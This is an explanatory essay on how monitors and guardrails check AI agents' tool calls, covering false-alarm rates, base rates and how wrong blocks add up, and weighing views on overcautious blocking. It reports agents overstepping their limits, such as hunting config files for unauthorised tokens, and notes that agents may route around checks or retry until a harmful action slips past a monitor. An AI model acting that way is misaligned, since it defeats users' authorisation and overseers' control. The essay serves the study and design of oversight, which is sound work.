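# Why overcautious monitors can lower both safety and task success in agent pipelines

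## How monitors check an agent's actions, and the errors they make

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools to do things like run commands, send messages and edit files. Because these actions change things outside the conversation, developers often place a monitor between the agent and its tools. A monitor is any check outside the agent that judges its proposed actions and can stop them. Engineers also call it a guardrail, verifier or critic. An agent pipeline consists of the agent, its tools, its monitor, the people who approve actions and the software that connects them.

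A monitor can err by allowing a harmful action or by blocking a harmless one. Blocking a harmless action can also affect safety, because the agent or the person in charge of it must then find another way to handle the task, which may be safer or riskier than the blocked action. Researchers and engineers disagree about how much this matters. Part of the disagreement is about how often monitors err and how those errors accumulate.

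### One task, call by call

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test and push the fix. The agent proposes a tool call, and the surrounding software holds it until the monitor approves it. The software then runs the call and returns the output to the agent, which proposes the next one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a pipeline for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans have used this pipeline by default since August, so its rules make a fair example.

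The agent first reads the test file and searches the source code. A fixed list allows both calls because neither can change anything. Next, the agent edits a source file inside the project, which another rule allows because the developer can review the edit through version control. Then the agent runs the test suite with a shell command. Shell commands can do nearly anything, so a second language model checks this call. The model receives the developer's messages and the agent's tool calls, and quickly decides whether to allow or block the command, under an instruction to err towards blocking. If it decides to block, it reviews the command again, this time reasoning at length. It never receives the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or the tools' outputs, where an attacker might have planted instructions.

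The tests need a missing package, so the agent installs it. The monitor's instructions make an exception for packages that the project already declares. Finally, the agent pushes its work. The instructions also make an exception for pushes to the session's own branch, but they include a rule to block pushes straight to the main branch.

If the monitor had stopped the package install, it would have made a wrong block, which means stopping a harmless action. Some wrong blocks happen because information is withheld from the monitor. Anthropic concedes that if an agent proposes to cancel a job the user never named, a monitor that can't see tool outputs cannot tell whether the agent looked the name up or made it up.

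### Rules, classifiers and reviewers

Fixed rules are the cheapest monitors to run, but they can be poor at telling misconduct from faithful work. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested a set of 847 text patterns on model-generated runs of coding agents. The patterns flagged 86% of the runs in which the agent went rogue and 78% of the runs in which it did its job faithfully. Patterns match the form of a command, and rogue and faithful agents often use commands that look alike. In the rogue runs, the first flag came on average five steps before the agent did anything wrong, so many of the apparent catches were false alarms. A language-model judge flagged 95% of the rogue runs and 5.6% of the faithful ones.

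Rules can also be more specific to the task. In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, Shavit (2026) has a language model write a plan from the user's request before the agent starts. The plan lists the tools the task needs, their arguments, and the order of the calls. Ordinary code then compares each call with the plan in about six microseconds.

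A trained classifier learns from labelled examples and scores each action. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a small neural network trained on agent runs, takes about 25 milliseconds per call. A language-model reviewer is slower because it reads the request and the proposed action and reasons in words. Shavit's reviewer takes a median of 3.6 seconds. Many pipelines therefore run a fast check first and a slower one after it.

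The number of false alarms that remain depends heavily on how the fast check and the slow reviewer are connected. In Anthropic's and Shavit's designs, the slow reviewer re-examines what the fast check flagged, so it can overturn false alarms. Shavit's reviewer overturned 23 of 73 flags on harmless calls and only 1 of 238 on harmful ones. Felicia and colleagues tried a chain in which text patterns decided every case they scored as clear and sent only the doubtful ones to the language model. It still flagged 44% of the faithful runs, because false alarms that the patterns scored as clear never reached the language model.

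Monitors also differ in how much of the run they consider. Lin and colleagues give the example of an agent that locates an internal file, moves it into a workspace folder and later creates a public sharing link. Each step looks routine on its own, but together they expose confidential data. To catch such sequences, DreamGuard keeps a running summary of the task from one call to the next. The summary also helps it avoid flagging harmless work. When its developers removed the summary, DreamGuard flagged every unsafe run on one benchmark, but its false alarm rate on safe runs rose from 9.8% to 73.7%.

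### Counting the errors

The standard measures come from one table. The numbers below are invented, for a monitor that checks 100,000 proposed actions.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless actions | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| All actions | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

The base rate is the share of proposed actions that are harmful, which in the table is 100 of 100,000, or 0.1%. Recall is the share of harmful actions that the monitor catches (90%), and the miss rate is the share it lets through (10%). The false positive rate is the share of harmless actions that it flags (999 of 99,900, or 1%). Precision is the share of flagged actions that are harmful (90 of 1,089, or about 8%).

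Most monitors that produce a score flag an action when its score reaches a threshold. Lowering the threshold moves actions from the "passed" column to the "flagged" column in both rows, so recall and the false positive rate rise together. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) reports results for one leak detector at two thresholds. At the lower threshold, the detector caught 82% of leaking calls and flagged 5.5% of the calls in runs where the agent had refused to leak. At the higher threshold, it flagged 0.1% of those calls but caught only 21% of leaking calls.

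A monitor's false positive rate depends on the traffic it checks. With the same thresholds, DreamGuard flagged 3.7% of safe runs on the benchmark that supplied its training data and 29.4% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of tool-use tasks with planted instructions. Developers therefore have to measure the rate in their own deployment, using actions that someone has labelled as harmful or harmless. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) points out that the share of actions a monitor blocks cannot replace this measurement. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, include a denial, and takes this as evidence that the monitor is useful and does not slow legitimate tasks. The figure supports neither claim, because it does not separate correct denials from incorrect ones.

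### Why most flags are false

The monitor in the table is right about 99% of all actions, and yet eleven of every twelve flags are false. Harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by a thousand to one, so a small error rate among them produces more flags than a high success rate among the rest. With base rate *b*, recall *r* and false positive rate *f*,

precision = *b r* / (*b r* + (1 − *b*) *f*).

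When *b* is tiny, precision depends mostly on the false positive rate, *f*. Perfect recall would raise the precision in the table only from 8% to 9%, while cutting *f* to a tenth of its value would raise it to 47%.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) calculates what share of an intrusion detector's alarms are real when break-ins are rare. It first gives a medical example. If a test is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. The paper then considers a hypothetical computer installation that produces a million log records a day and suffers two break-ins, each affecting ten records. Even a detector that catches every break-in record needs a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real.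 If recall drops to 70%, that share falls only to 58%. If the false positive rate instead rises to 1 in 1,000, with recall still at 100%, the share falls to about 2%.

Nobody has a good figure for the base rate among real agents. The closest estimate comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), in which the company's model Claude classified 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Irreversibility is a rough proxy for harm, since most irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer, are proper, and some harmful actions can be undone. Even if all the calls in that 0.8% had been harmful, the monitor in the table would reach a precision of only 42%, so most of its flags would be false.

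Test sets contain far more harm than this, which makes monitors look more precise than they would be in use. Felicia and colleagues corrected for this in part by assuming that 8.1% of runs go rogue. At that rate, 60% of the language-model judge's flags are correct, compared with 9% of the flags raised by text patterns. In *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026), monitors classified 324 actions by agents that operate a desktop computer, 40% of which were unsafe. When one monitor labelled an action unsafe, it was right 82% of the time, but it caught only 21% of the unsafe actions. If its error rates stayed the same and only one action in a thousand were unsafe, fewer than 1% of its unsafe labels would be correct.

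### How wrong blocks build up over a long task

A monitor checks an agent's actions many times during a long task. If it wrongly blocks each harmless action with probability *f*, and the errors are independent, then checking *n* harmless actions produces *n* × *f* wrong blocks on average, and the chance of no wrong blocks is (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

Anthropic measured wrong-block rates of 0.4% for its full monitor and 8.5% for the quick first stage alone, using its own staff's traffic. At 0.4%, 200 checked actions produce 0.8 wrong blocks on average, with about a 55% chance of at least one. At 8.5%, they produce 17 on average, and the chance of completing even 20 actions without a wrong block is only about 17%. The chance of at least one wrong block reaches 50% after about 173 actions at the lower rate and about 8 at the higher rate.

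This is also why a rate per action and a rate per run are hard to compare by eye. The judge that Felicia and colleagues tested flagged 5.6% of faithful runs. Runs in their dataset average 12.7 steps, so a rate of about 0.45% per action, close to the 0.4%, would produce the same result. The leak detector's rate per call can likewise be converted to a rate per run. Runs in which the agent refused had a median of 23 calls, so a rate of 5.5% per call would put at least one false flag in roughly 73% of such runs, compared with 2% at a rate of 0.1% per call.

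Real errors cluster, so treating them as independent is a simplification. When Shavit replayed the logs of an older agent on AgentDojo, the strictest version of the plan check flagged 25.0% of harmless calls. The runs were three to five calls long, so independent errors would have affected between 58% and 76% of harmless tasks, but the check affected 40.4%. One fault can cause several flags. If the plan omits a tool that the task needs, every use of that tool counts as a violation, and later calls that depend on it may fail too. Clustering doesn't change the average number of wrong blocks, but it concentrates them in fewer tasks. The 55% above is therefore probably too high, but a task with one wrong block is likely to have more.

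### What can follow a flag

A flag by itself stops nothing. The designer of the pipeline chooses what comes next, and the choices run roughly from mild to severe:

- Log the flag and let the action run.
- Warn the agent. Anthropic's pipeline does this when a tool's output looks like planted instructions: the agent still receives the output, with a note to treat it as suspect.
- Ask a person to approve or reject the action.
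- Refuse the action, tell the agent why, and let it carry on with the task. Anthropic calls this deny-and-continue. The rule-based checks in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) work in a similar way, with corrective feedback to the agent and an alert to a person once the agent has used up its retries.
- End the run. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan do so when the monitor has rejected three proposals at the same point. Anthropic's pipeline stops the agent after three denials in a row or twenty in total and turns to a person, or shuts the process down if there is no person to ask.

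A false flag blocks an action only when something enforces it. If the 999 false flags in the table only went to a log, they would waste a reviewer's time. If each one ended a run, they would spoil up to 999 tasks, while 90 harmful actions would be prevented. Some designs set thresholds according to what a flag does. DreamGuard uses one threshold for holding an action and another, which allows fewer false alarms, for blocking it outright. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* recommends its stricter threshold where a flag halts the agent.

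### What counts as overcautious

A monitor is overcautious at settings where more caution adds wrong blocks faster than it prevents harm. This depends on both the setting and the traffic being checked, so a high number of blocks is not enough to show that a monitor is overcautious.

In Shavit's results, adding a check on the order of calls to the checks on tools and arguments cut successful attacks from 5.5% to 3.3% of attacked runs, but raised the share of harmless tasks blocked at least once from 16.2% to 31.1%. If one task in a hundred came under attack, 10,000 tasks would see about two fewer successful attacks and about 1,475 more harmless tasks blocked. At that attack rate, the ordering check is overcautious unless preventing one successful attack is worth interrupting roughly 670 harmless tasks. Even this estimate overstates the check's benefit, because replaying old logs assumes that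 a blocked agent finds no other way to reach the same goal.

A correct block can be mistaken for an error because it is inconvenient. Anthropic describes an agent that met a login error halfway through a task and began to search configuration files for other access tokens. Another token might well have let it finish the task, but the user had never authorised its use, so the block was correct despite the delay. The right decision is less clear in another case, where a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" and it began deleting branches on the shared server. A block is correct if the user meant only the local copies and wrong if they meant all of them, and the request alone does not make clear which they meant. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan also tell their monitors to stop actions that are harmless but unrelated to the task. They score such a stop as correct, although a strict count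 of harmless actions stopped would include it.

The other is the agent's own refusal. An agent may decline a request or ignore planted instructions with no monitor involved, and a user who finds the task undone may not know whether the agent or the monitor stopped it. Loosening the monitor will not fix an agent that refuses too much. But an agent that proposes fewer harmful actions lowers the base rate, so a larger share of an unchanged monitor's flags fall on harmless work. In a small live trial with GPT-5.2 and no defence in place, Shavit found that the agent followed planted instructions in none of 20 runs.

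## Three views of a cautious monitor

People who build and study monitors disagree about how much wrong blocks matter. Some consider them a minor drawback of preventing harm and want monitors to block any doubtful action. Others argue that wrong blocks cause harm of their own. A third group thinks the number of wrong blocks matters less than what the agent can do after one. These views overlap in practice, and Anthropic's engineers draw on all three, but each view leads to a different prediction about the effect of making a monitor stricter.

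### Block when in doubt

The case for blocking by default is older than AI agents. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight principles for designing systems that control access to stored information. One of them, which the paper credits to E. Glaser, is fail-safe defaults: the system refuses access unless a rule grants it, rather than allowing everything that no rule forbids.

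They compare how the two designs fail. If a designer forgets to grant a permission, a legitimate user is soon refused, and someone can correct the mistake. Forgetting to forbid something may go unnoticed in normal use, because the system allows it. Designers of large systems always overlook something, so it is safer if their oversights lead to refusals.

An agent that can run shell commands can do far more things than any designer could list, so the argument applies easily to agents. Anthropic applies it to consent by instructing its monitor to treat whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. *Governed MCP* (2026), a design that checks tool calls in the operating system's kernel, applies it to breakdowns by denying every call while the model that judges them is unavailable.

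A cost calculation supports the same policy. Let *p* be the probability that a proposed action is harmful, C_block the cost of a wrong block, and C_harm the cost of a missed harm. Allowing the action has an expected cost of *p* × C_harm, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_block. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

*p* > C_block / (C_block + C_harm).

If a missed harm is 1,000 times as bad as a wrong block, the monitor should block any action whose chance of being harmful is above 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. Among 1,000 actions that each have a 0.2% chance of being harmful, about two are harmful and 998 are harmless. Blocking them all would produce about 998 wrong blocks, while allowing them all would be about as bad as 2,000 wrong blocks. The monitor should therefore block these actions, even though each is almost certainly harmless.

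Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives a more general rule, in which correct decisions can have costs and benefits too. In one of the paper's examples, a bank decides whether to approve card payments. The bank loses the full amount if it approves a fraudulent payment and earns 2% on a legitimate one. Refusing a legitimate payment costs it $20 because the customer is annoyed, and refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $1,000 payment once the chance of fraud passes about 4%, but a $50 payment only once it passes about 23%. By the same logic, a monitor should block the deletion of a production database at a much lower level of suspicion than the deletion of a scratch file.

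People who reason this way can accept a large share of false flags. The monitor in the earlier table raised eleven false flags for every correct one. Its flags would still be worth raising if a missed harm were more than about eleven times as bad as a wrong block.

They can also point out that removing false alarms means missing more harmful actions. Anthropic's slow second stage cut the false positive rate from 8.5% to 0.4%, but the miss rate rose from 6.6% to 17% on a set of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. If one action in a thousand were harmful, then in every 100,000 checked actions the second stage would prevent about 8,100 wrong blocks and let through about ten more harmful actions. The quick, strict stage alone would be the better choice if one missed harmful action did more harm than about 800 wrong blocks. The 800 is a rough figure because the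 miss rate comes from only 52 actions, but leaking a company's credentials could plausibly do that much harm.

When harm is severe enough and risky actions are common, the best policy is to stop nearly everything. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, looked for the policy with the lowest total penalty on 125 coding-agent actions, about two thirds of which called for a person's approval or an outright block. Letting through one of the worst actions carried 50 times the penalty of a false alarm. The policy with the lowest total penalty sent almost every action to a person.

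Attackers strengthen the case for caution because they search for gaps in a monitor and need only one. Saltzer and Schroeder call security a negative requirement: the system must prevent all unauthorised use, and its designers can prove that it does only by showing that they anticipated every possible threat. Ordinary users seldom try improper routes, so a lenient monitor may run for a long time without visible problems, and its record in ordinary traffic is weak evidence of how it would perform under attack. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent safety, accepts that stricter policies may block some harmless actions but favours policies that tighten when the system is uncertain or suspects an attack. In the formula, a suspected attack raises *p* for every action the agent proposes, so more of them cross the threshold.

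### False alarms are a hazard

After a block, the user still needs the task done, and the agent is usually still working on it. If the agent substitutes something worse or stops halfway through, or if the user turns the monitor off, C_block includes harm as well as the short delay counted in the formula above.

Even a small chance that a wrong block causes serious harm changes the result. Suppose one wrong block in a hundred leads to a harm as severe as one the monitor misses. If that harm is 1,000 units, the average loss from a wrong block rises from 1 unit to 11, and the threshold for blocking rises from 0.1% to 1.1%. Used alone, Anthropic's strict first stage would then cause more than eight times as much loss through its extra wrong blocks as it prevented by reducing misses.

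Correct blocks can backfire too. Elkan's rule gives sensible answers only if a wrong decision has a worse outcome than a right one. If blocking a harmful action reliably led the agent to do something worse, this condition would fail, and the best policy would be never to block. Nobody argues that agents are this bad in general, but the extreme case shows that the rule depends on an assumption about what happens after a block.

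**What the agent does next.** *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to specify and enforce safe behaviour, argues that an agent that cannot carry out its plan will look for another way to the same goal, including ways around the check, instead of failing gracefully. The survey argues that agents also look for alternatives when overly conservative rules block a legitimate route. These wrong blocks are a particular problem because they remove a harmless option and leave the agent to choose among the rest. The survey's main evidence is a single experiment with customer-service agents, reported in *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), and the survey rates the certainty of the finding as very low.

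*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, also notes that agents are built to seek alternative paths after a denial. It reports that agents can do more than the user asked while staying within their permissions, so a substitute action may be unwelcome without breaking any rule. However, according to *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026), only some agents find another route, while others retry or give up.

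*Toward Safe LLM Agents* hypothesizes that a block might disrupt an agent by putting it in a situation unlike its training, since refusals may be rare in the records from which agents learn. Suppose an agent makes a mistake with probability ε at each of *T* steps. If mistakes don't affect later steps, the agent makes about *T*ε mistakes on average. If the first mistake instead puts it in an unfamiliar situation and it then errs at every later step, the total can grow in proportion to *T*²ε. With 50 steps and an error rate of 1%, the average rises from half a mistake to about 11. This is a worst case, and no study in the survey tests whether blocks have this effect.

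A block may also leave a task partly done. Suppose an agent is replacing a database password. It changes the password on the server, and then the monitor blocks the edit to the file where other programs read it. The two changes would have been harmless together, but with only the first one made, none of the programs can log in. Saltzer and Schroeder described a similar problem with withdrawing access to a file while someone is using it. Letting the person finish may be unacceptable, but cutting them off at once may severely disrupt their work.

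**What people do.** Besides fail-safe defaults, Saltzer and Schroeder's eight principles include psychological acceptability, which requires protection to be so easy to use that people routinely apply it correctly. *Parallax* (2026), which proposes a separate safety layer for agents, warns that blocking legitimate actions erodes users' trust and gives them a reason to disable the layer, as happened with overly aggressive antivirus software. An overcautious monitor can therefore lower safety by leading users to switch it off.

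Asking a person to decide can also lower safety. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of incidents in which agents mishandled files, concludes that frequent prompts with too little information drive users to allow everything. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that an "always allow" setting relieves fatigue but quietly widens what the agent may do. A user who clicks it because of a false alarm may also allow later actions that the monitor would have been right to stop.

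Researchers who study alarms made the same argument before AI agents existed. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) describe the cry-wolf effect, in which frequent false alarms lead operators to ignore even correct automated warnings. They cite earlier work by Sorkin and Woods suggesting that a person with an alarm may outperform a person alone only when the false alarm rate is fairly low.

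Turan applies this reasoning to agents by comparing two monitors. One sends five actions a day to a reviewer, and the other sends five hundred. The second can be less safe even though a person looks at more of what the agent does. By the three-hundredth routine request, the reviewer is tired and used to clicking "approve", and may approve a dangerous action that a fresh reviewer would have caught. Escalating almost everything was the best policy only on the assumption that the reviewer never tires. Attackers can also exploit overcaution, because a harmful action can slip past a reviewer who has already seen too many harmless ones. Turan shows this with a simulated reviewer whose accuracy falls as the load grows, so the result illustrates the argument but doesn't measure how quickly real people tire.

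### The response decides

The damage from wrong blocks depends on what happens after a block as well as on the false positive rate. If every block ended the session, even Anthropic's low error rate could cause about half of all tasks with 200 checked actions to fail. Under deny-and-continue, a wrong block usually leads to a single retry. Anthropic calls false positives "survivable" under this design because the agent reconsiders and usually finds another path.

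Developers should therefore work on reducing the harm from each wrong block, by changing what the agent receives and what it may do next, instead of adjusting the threshold. *AgentGuard* (2026) describes a system that learns rules from coding agents' past mistakes. It reports that the main remaining challenge is that, after a rule fires, agents abandon work they could have completed safely. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about critics that predict whether an agent will fail at its task. Even an accurate critic can do damage, they argue, because the bottleneck is how well the agent uses a correction partway through the task.

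The simplest improvement is to give a reason with each block, as Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan's monitor does. Anthropic's denial message also includes an instruction to look for a safer path and not to work around the block.

A monitor's explanation is most useful when it helps the agent keep the harmless part of a task. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, argue that monitors need more options than allowing or blocking a plan, because many risky plans are only partly harmful. For example, a user might ask for a summary of some web pages, one of which contains a planted instruction to send the user's files elsewhere. Allowing the plan would leak the files, while blocking it would leave the user without a summary. Their monitor has a third option, "update", which tells the agent what is wrong with the plan so that it can drop the planted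 instruction and still write the summary. The feedback covers the user's intention, the agent's reasoning and the proposed action, and is much more specific than an earlier system's general advice to try safer tools.

Sah and colleagues describe a case in which this kind of correction worked. An airline agent was about to change a passenger's booking without checking the passenger's identity. The monitor rejected the call and named the missing step. The agent then asked for identification and completed the change properly. Sah and colleagues want monitors to provide such recovery steps routinely. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* goes further, proposing that the system itself should generate a safe replacement for the part of the plan that broke a rule, although none of the systems it reviews can fully do this.

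Other responses address tasks left half-finished and tired reviewers. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* lists dry runs, staged execution and compensating actions, which undo or offset earlier steps. With such tools, a pipeline could restore the old database password after a block instead of leaving every program locked out. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission prompts should show whether an action can be undone, which would help people decide which prompts to check closely. A person can also approve a whole plan once instead of each step separately.

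The weakness of deny-and-continue is that a compromised agent gets the same explanation and chance to retry as a well-behaved one, and each attempt is another chance to get a harmful action past the monitor. Anthropic limits the number of denials to contain this risk. Even supporters of deny-and-continue therefore need to decide when the pipeline should stop allowing retries, which again means weighing the benefits of caution against its drawbacks.

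### Where the views part

Five questions divide the three views. The table gives the answer that each one leads its supporters to expect.

| Question | Block when in doubt | False alarms are a hazard | The response decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do wrong blocks cost completed tasks? | Some, but lost work is cheap compared with a missed harm | Many, because one block can upset the steps after it | Many if a flag ends the run, few if the agent can revise its action |
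| Do blocked agents turn to riskier substitutes? | Seldom with success, because the monitor checks the substitute too | Often enough to cancel much of the benefit of blocking | Mainly when the agent receives a bare refusal and no safer route |
| Do blocks leave harmful partial states? | Occasionally, but stopping is still safer than running a doubtful action | Yes, and a stricter monitor leaves more of them | Only where the pipeline can neither finish the task nor undo it |
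| How do people react to frequent flags? | They put up with the delay and report mistakes, which developers then fix | They approve without reading, or turn the monitor off | It depends on how many flags reach a person and what the prompt shows |
| Do better responses cure the trouble? | They save some work, but give a harmful agent more attempts | Only in part, so developers must still reduce false alarms | Largely, even if the false positive rate stays the same |

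Supporters of all three views expect wrong blocks to leave some work undone, so evidence on lost tasks cannot settle the dispute alone. Whether agents substitute harmful actions for blocked ones matters more, because it determines whether C_block includes harm. Advocates of strict blocking have a good reply in another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, complete mediation, which requires a check on every access. If the monitor examines the substitute as carefully as the original action, a harmful substitute gets through only as often as any other harmful action.

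The reply is weaker where the check is incomplete. Anthropic's monitor, for instance, doesn't examine file edits inside the project, and few monitors examine what a frustrated user does by hand. Repeated attempts also raise the chance that a harmful action gets through. If a monitor misses 10% of harmful actions and its errors are independent, an agent that makes five harmful attempts has about a 41% chance of getting at least one past it. We can only learn how often blocked agents make such attempts, particularly after a wrong block, by observing them.

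To test whether better responses help, an experimenter would have to keep the monitor's decisions the same and change only what happens after a flag. Otherwise, a system that gives better feedback might do well because its monitor also makes fewer mistakes. The agents that Sah and colleagues studied received the monitor's criticism after each block, but most still failed to complete their tasks, which gives some reason to doubt that feedback alone is enough.

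## Whether interventions and wrong blocks cost completed tasks

Interrupting an agent can ruin a task, but it can also rescue one that was about to fail, so an evaluation of a monitor should count both effects. Vasudev and colleagues provide a formula that weighs them against each other.

### Rescued tasks and ruined tasks

Suppose an agent attempts *N* tasks twice, first alone and then with a critic that can interrupt it. Alone, it fails *F* tasks and completes *S*. With the critic, it completes *C* of the tasks it had failed but fails *B* of those it had completed, so the number of completed tasks changes by *C* − *B*.

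The formula expresses this change through three rates. The baseline failure rate, *p*, is *F*/*N*. The recovery rate, *r*, is *C*/*F*, the share of would-be failures that the intervention rescues. The disruption rate, *d*, is *B*/*S*, the share of would-be successes that it ruins. Dividing *C* − *B* by *N* gives

change in success rate = *p r* − (1 − *p*) *d*.

The change is positive when *p r* is larger than (1 − *p*) *d*, which rearranges to

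*p* > *d* / (*r* + *d*).

When an agent seldom fails, a critic that intervenes has more chances to ruin a task than to rescue one. If it rescues failing tasks at the same rate as it ruins succeeding ones, intervention helps only when the agent fails more than half the time.

Vasudev and colleagues tested this in a pilot with 50 tasks from ALFWorld, a benchmark of simulated household chores. Their agent, the small model Qwen-3-8B, failed about 89% of the tasks on its own. Intervention turned about 12% of those failures into successes, but it also turned about 56% of the successes into failures. At those rates, intervention should help only if the agent's failure rate is above 0.56 / (0.12 + 0.56), or about 82%. This agent's failure rate was above that threshold, and the expected gain is 0.893 × 0.12 − 0.107 × 0.56, or 4.7 percentage points.

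The pilot's success rate rose by 4.7 points, but the formula only rearranges the pilot's own counts, so testing it requires checking whether the pilot predicts later results. On the full set of 202 tasks, the agent's success rate rose from 5.8% to between 6.9% and 8.6%, depending on the type of intervention. The pilot correctly predicted a gain but overestimated its size. With the failure rate on the full set, its values of *r* and *d* imply a gain of about 8 points, while the largest observed gain was 2.8. One likely reason is that the agent completed only about five of the 50 pilot tasks in each run, which is very little data for estimating a disruption rate.

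### An accurate critic that made agents worse

The critic in these experiments is a small language model trained on 7,636 steps from agents' runs, each labeled by whether the run succeeded. It predicts failure well, with an AUROC of 0.94. This means that if we draw one step from a failed run and one from a successful run, the critic gives the step from the failed run a higher failure score about 94% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

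Vasudev and colleagues tested two interventions that take effect when the critic predicts a chance of failure above 60%. Rollback undoes the agent's last action and lets it try again. Append leaves the action in place and adds a warning that it may lead to failure. Neither intervention is a safety block, because the critic predicts whether a task will fail, not whether an action is harmful. But rollback puts the agent in much the same position as if a monitor had blocked its action and told it to carry on.

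The effect varied widely between agents. On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, rollback left the success rate of the model GLM-4.7 unchanged at 70% but cut MiniMax-M2.1's from 64% to 38%. Rollback must have made MiniMax-M2.1 fail at least 41% (26/64) of the questions it would have answered correctly alone. The paper lists a disruption rate of only 35% for this model across its two question-answering benchmarks, which is too low to produce the losses it reports, so the success rates are the safer evidence. On the second benchmark, 30 harder tasks from GAIA, every version of the intervention made every model perform worse.

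MiniMax-M2.1's performance fell more than GLM-4.7's mainly because of how it responded to interventions, not how often they occurred. With the same settings, the critic intervened about 2.8 times per task for MiniMax-M2.1 and 2.5 times for GLM-4.7.

Vasudev and colleagues also interrupted Qwen-3-8B at random, regardless of its mistakes. Its success rate on HotPotQA fell from 57% to 48% when they interrupted a fifth of its steps, and to 42% when they interrupted half. When they interrupted at random as often as the critic did, the success rate was 49%, compared with 51% for the critic, a difference too small to tell from noise. Most of the damage therefore came from interrupting the agent at all, and choosing the moment accurately hardly reduced it. At six threshold settings between 0.4 and 0.9, the success rate ranged from 43% to 54%, below the 57% that the agent reached alone.

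The ruined tasks were ones that the agent had completed within its first two steps when working alone. In one example, the agent immediately knew which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*. The critic interrupted it, so it began to search. The critic interrupted the search as well, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. Interruptions like these raised the share of HotPotQA questions that MiniMax-M2.1 left unanswered from 3% to 46%. Vasudev and colleagues therefore advise against intervening in the first two steps. That advice suits question answering, where an agent may finish in one step, better than safety monitoring, where the first command can be the harmful one.

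Even a perfect critic, which interrupted only tasks that were going to fail (*d* = 0), would have raised success on HotPotQA by only 4 to 8 points. Running each task twice and always picking the better result would have raised it by 7 to 11 points.

These numbers may not apply directly to current agents. The critic has only 0.6 billion parameters, Qwen-3-8B is also small, and all three agents are older than the models most developers now use. A critic with 14 billion parameters predicted failure no better, which suggests the critic's size was not the problem. The agents are a bigger uncertainty, because even these three reacted very differently to the same interruption. Vasudev and colleagues recommend measuring *p*, *r* and *d* for each agent on 50 to 100 of its own tasks before switching a critic on.

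### When a guardrail stops a robot

The trade-off is worse for a safety monitor than for a critic, because blocking a harmless action isn't meant to rescue the task. On harmless work, *r* is therefore close to zero and the formula reduces to a loss of (1 − *p*) × *d*. The disruption rate *d* is the share of otherwise successful tasks that suffer at least one wrong block, multiplied by the share of those tasks that the blocking ruins. A more accurate monitor lowers the first share, and a better response to flags lowers the second.

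*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) measured both wrong blocks and completed tasks. An embodied agent controls a robot, here a simulated one that does household chores. The researchers gave the agent 300 safe tasks and tested six guardrails in turn, some in several configurations. Without a guardrail, a GPT-4o agent completed 64.8% of the tasks. The last column below is 64.8% multiplied by the share of tasks that were not intercepted, which gives the completion rate if every intercepted task failed and the others succeeded at the usual rate.

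| Guardrail | Safe tasks intercepted | Tasks completed | Expected if every interception ruins the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 64.8% | 64.8% |
| AgentSpec (fixed rules, checks each action) | 3.4% | 63.8% | 62.6% |
| Llama Guard (classifier, reads the plan and an image) | 11.7% | 57.9% | 57.2% |
| EMBGuard (classifier, reads the plan and an image) | 19.4% | 50.5% | 52.2% |
| Llama Guard (reads the plan only) | 21.7% | 53.0% | 50.7% |
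| EMBGuard (reads the plan only) | 31.1% | 45.8% | 44.6% |
| RoboSafe (rules written by a language model, checks each action) | 91.0% | 11.3% | 5.8% |

The last two columns are close because a task can't be completed if the guardrail ends it when intercepting it. RoboSafe can instead propose a corrected action and let the agent continue. But if the tasks it didn't intercept succeeded at the usual rate, the agent completed only about 6% of those it did. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the agent, RoboSafe intercepted 75% of safe tasks, and completion fell from 62% to 21%.

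RoboSafe's caution did reduce harm. Wang and colleagues also gave the agents disguised instructions to do something dangerous, such as starting a fire. With GPT-4o as the agent, 48% of these instructions ended in harm in the simulator without a guardrail, compared with 6% with RoboSafe. Someone who favors blocking when in doubt could accept that tradeoff if the robot often received malicious instructions.

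In other cases, more wrong blocks did not reduce harm. When Llama Guard read the user's instruction before the agent had made a plan, it blocked 2.7% of safe tasks, and 20% of the dangerous instructions ended in harm. When it read the finished plan instead, it blocked 21.7% of safe tasks, eight times as many, and 21% of the dangerous instructions ended in harm. Wang and colleagues suggest that wrong blocks increased because a detailed plan contains verbs that look risky out of context.

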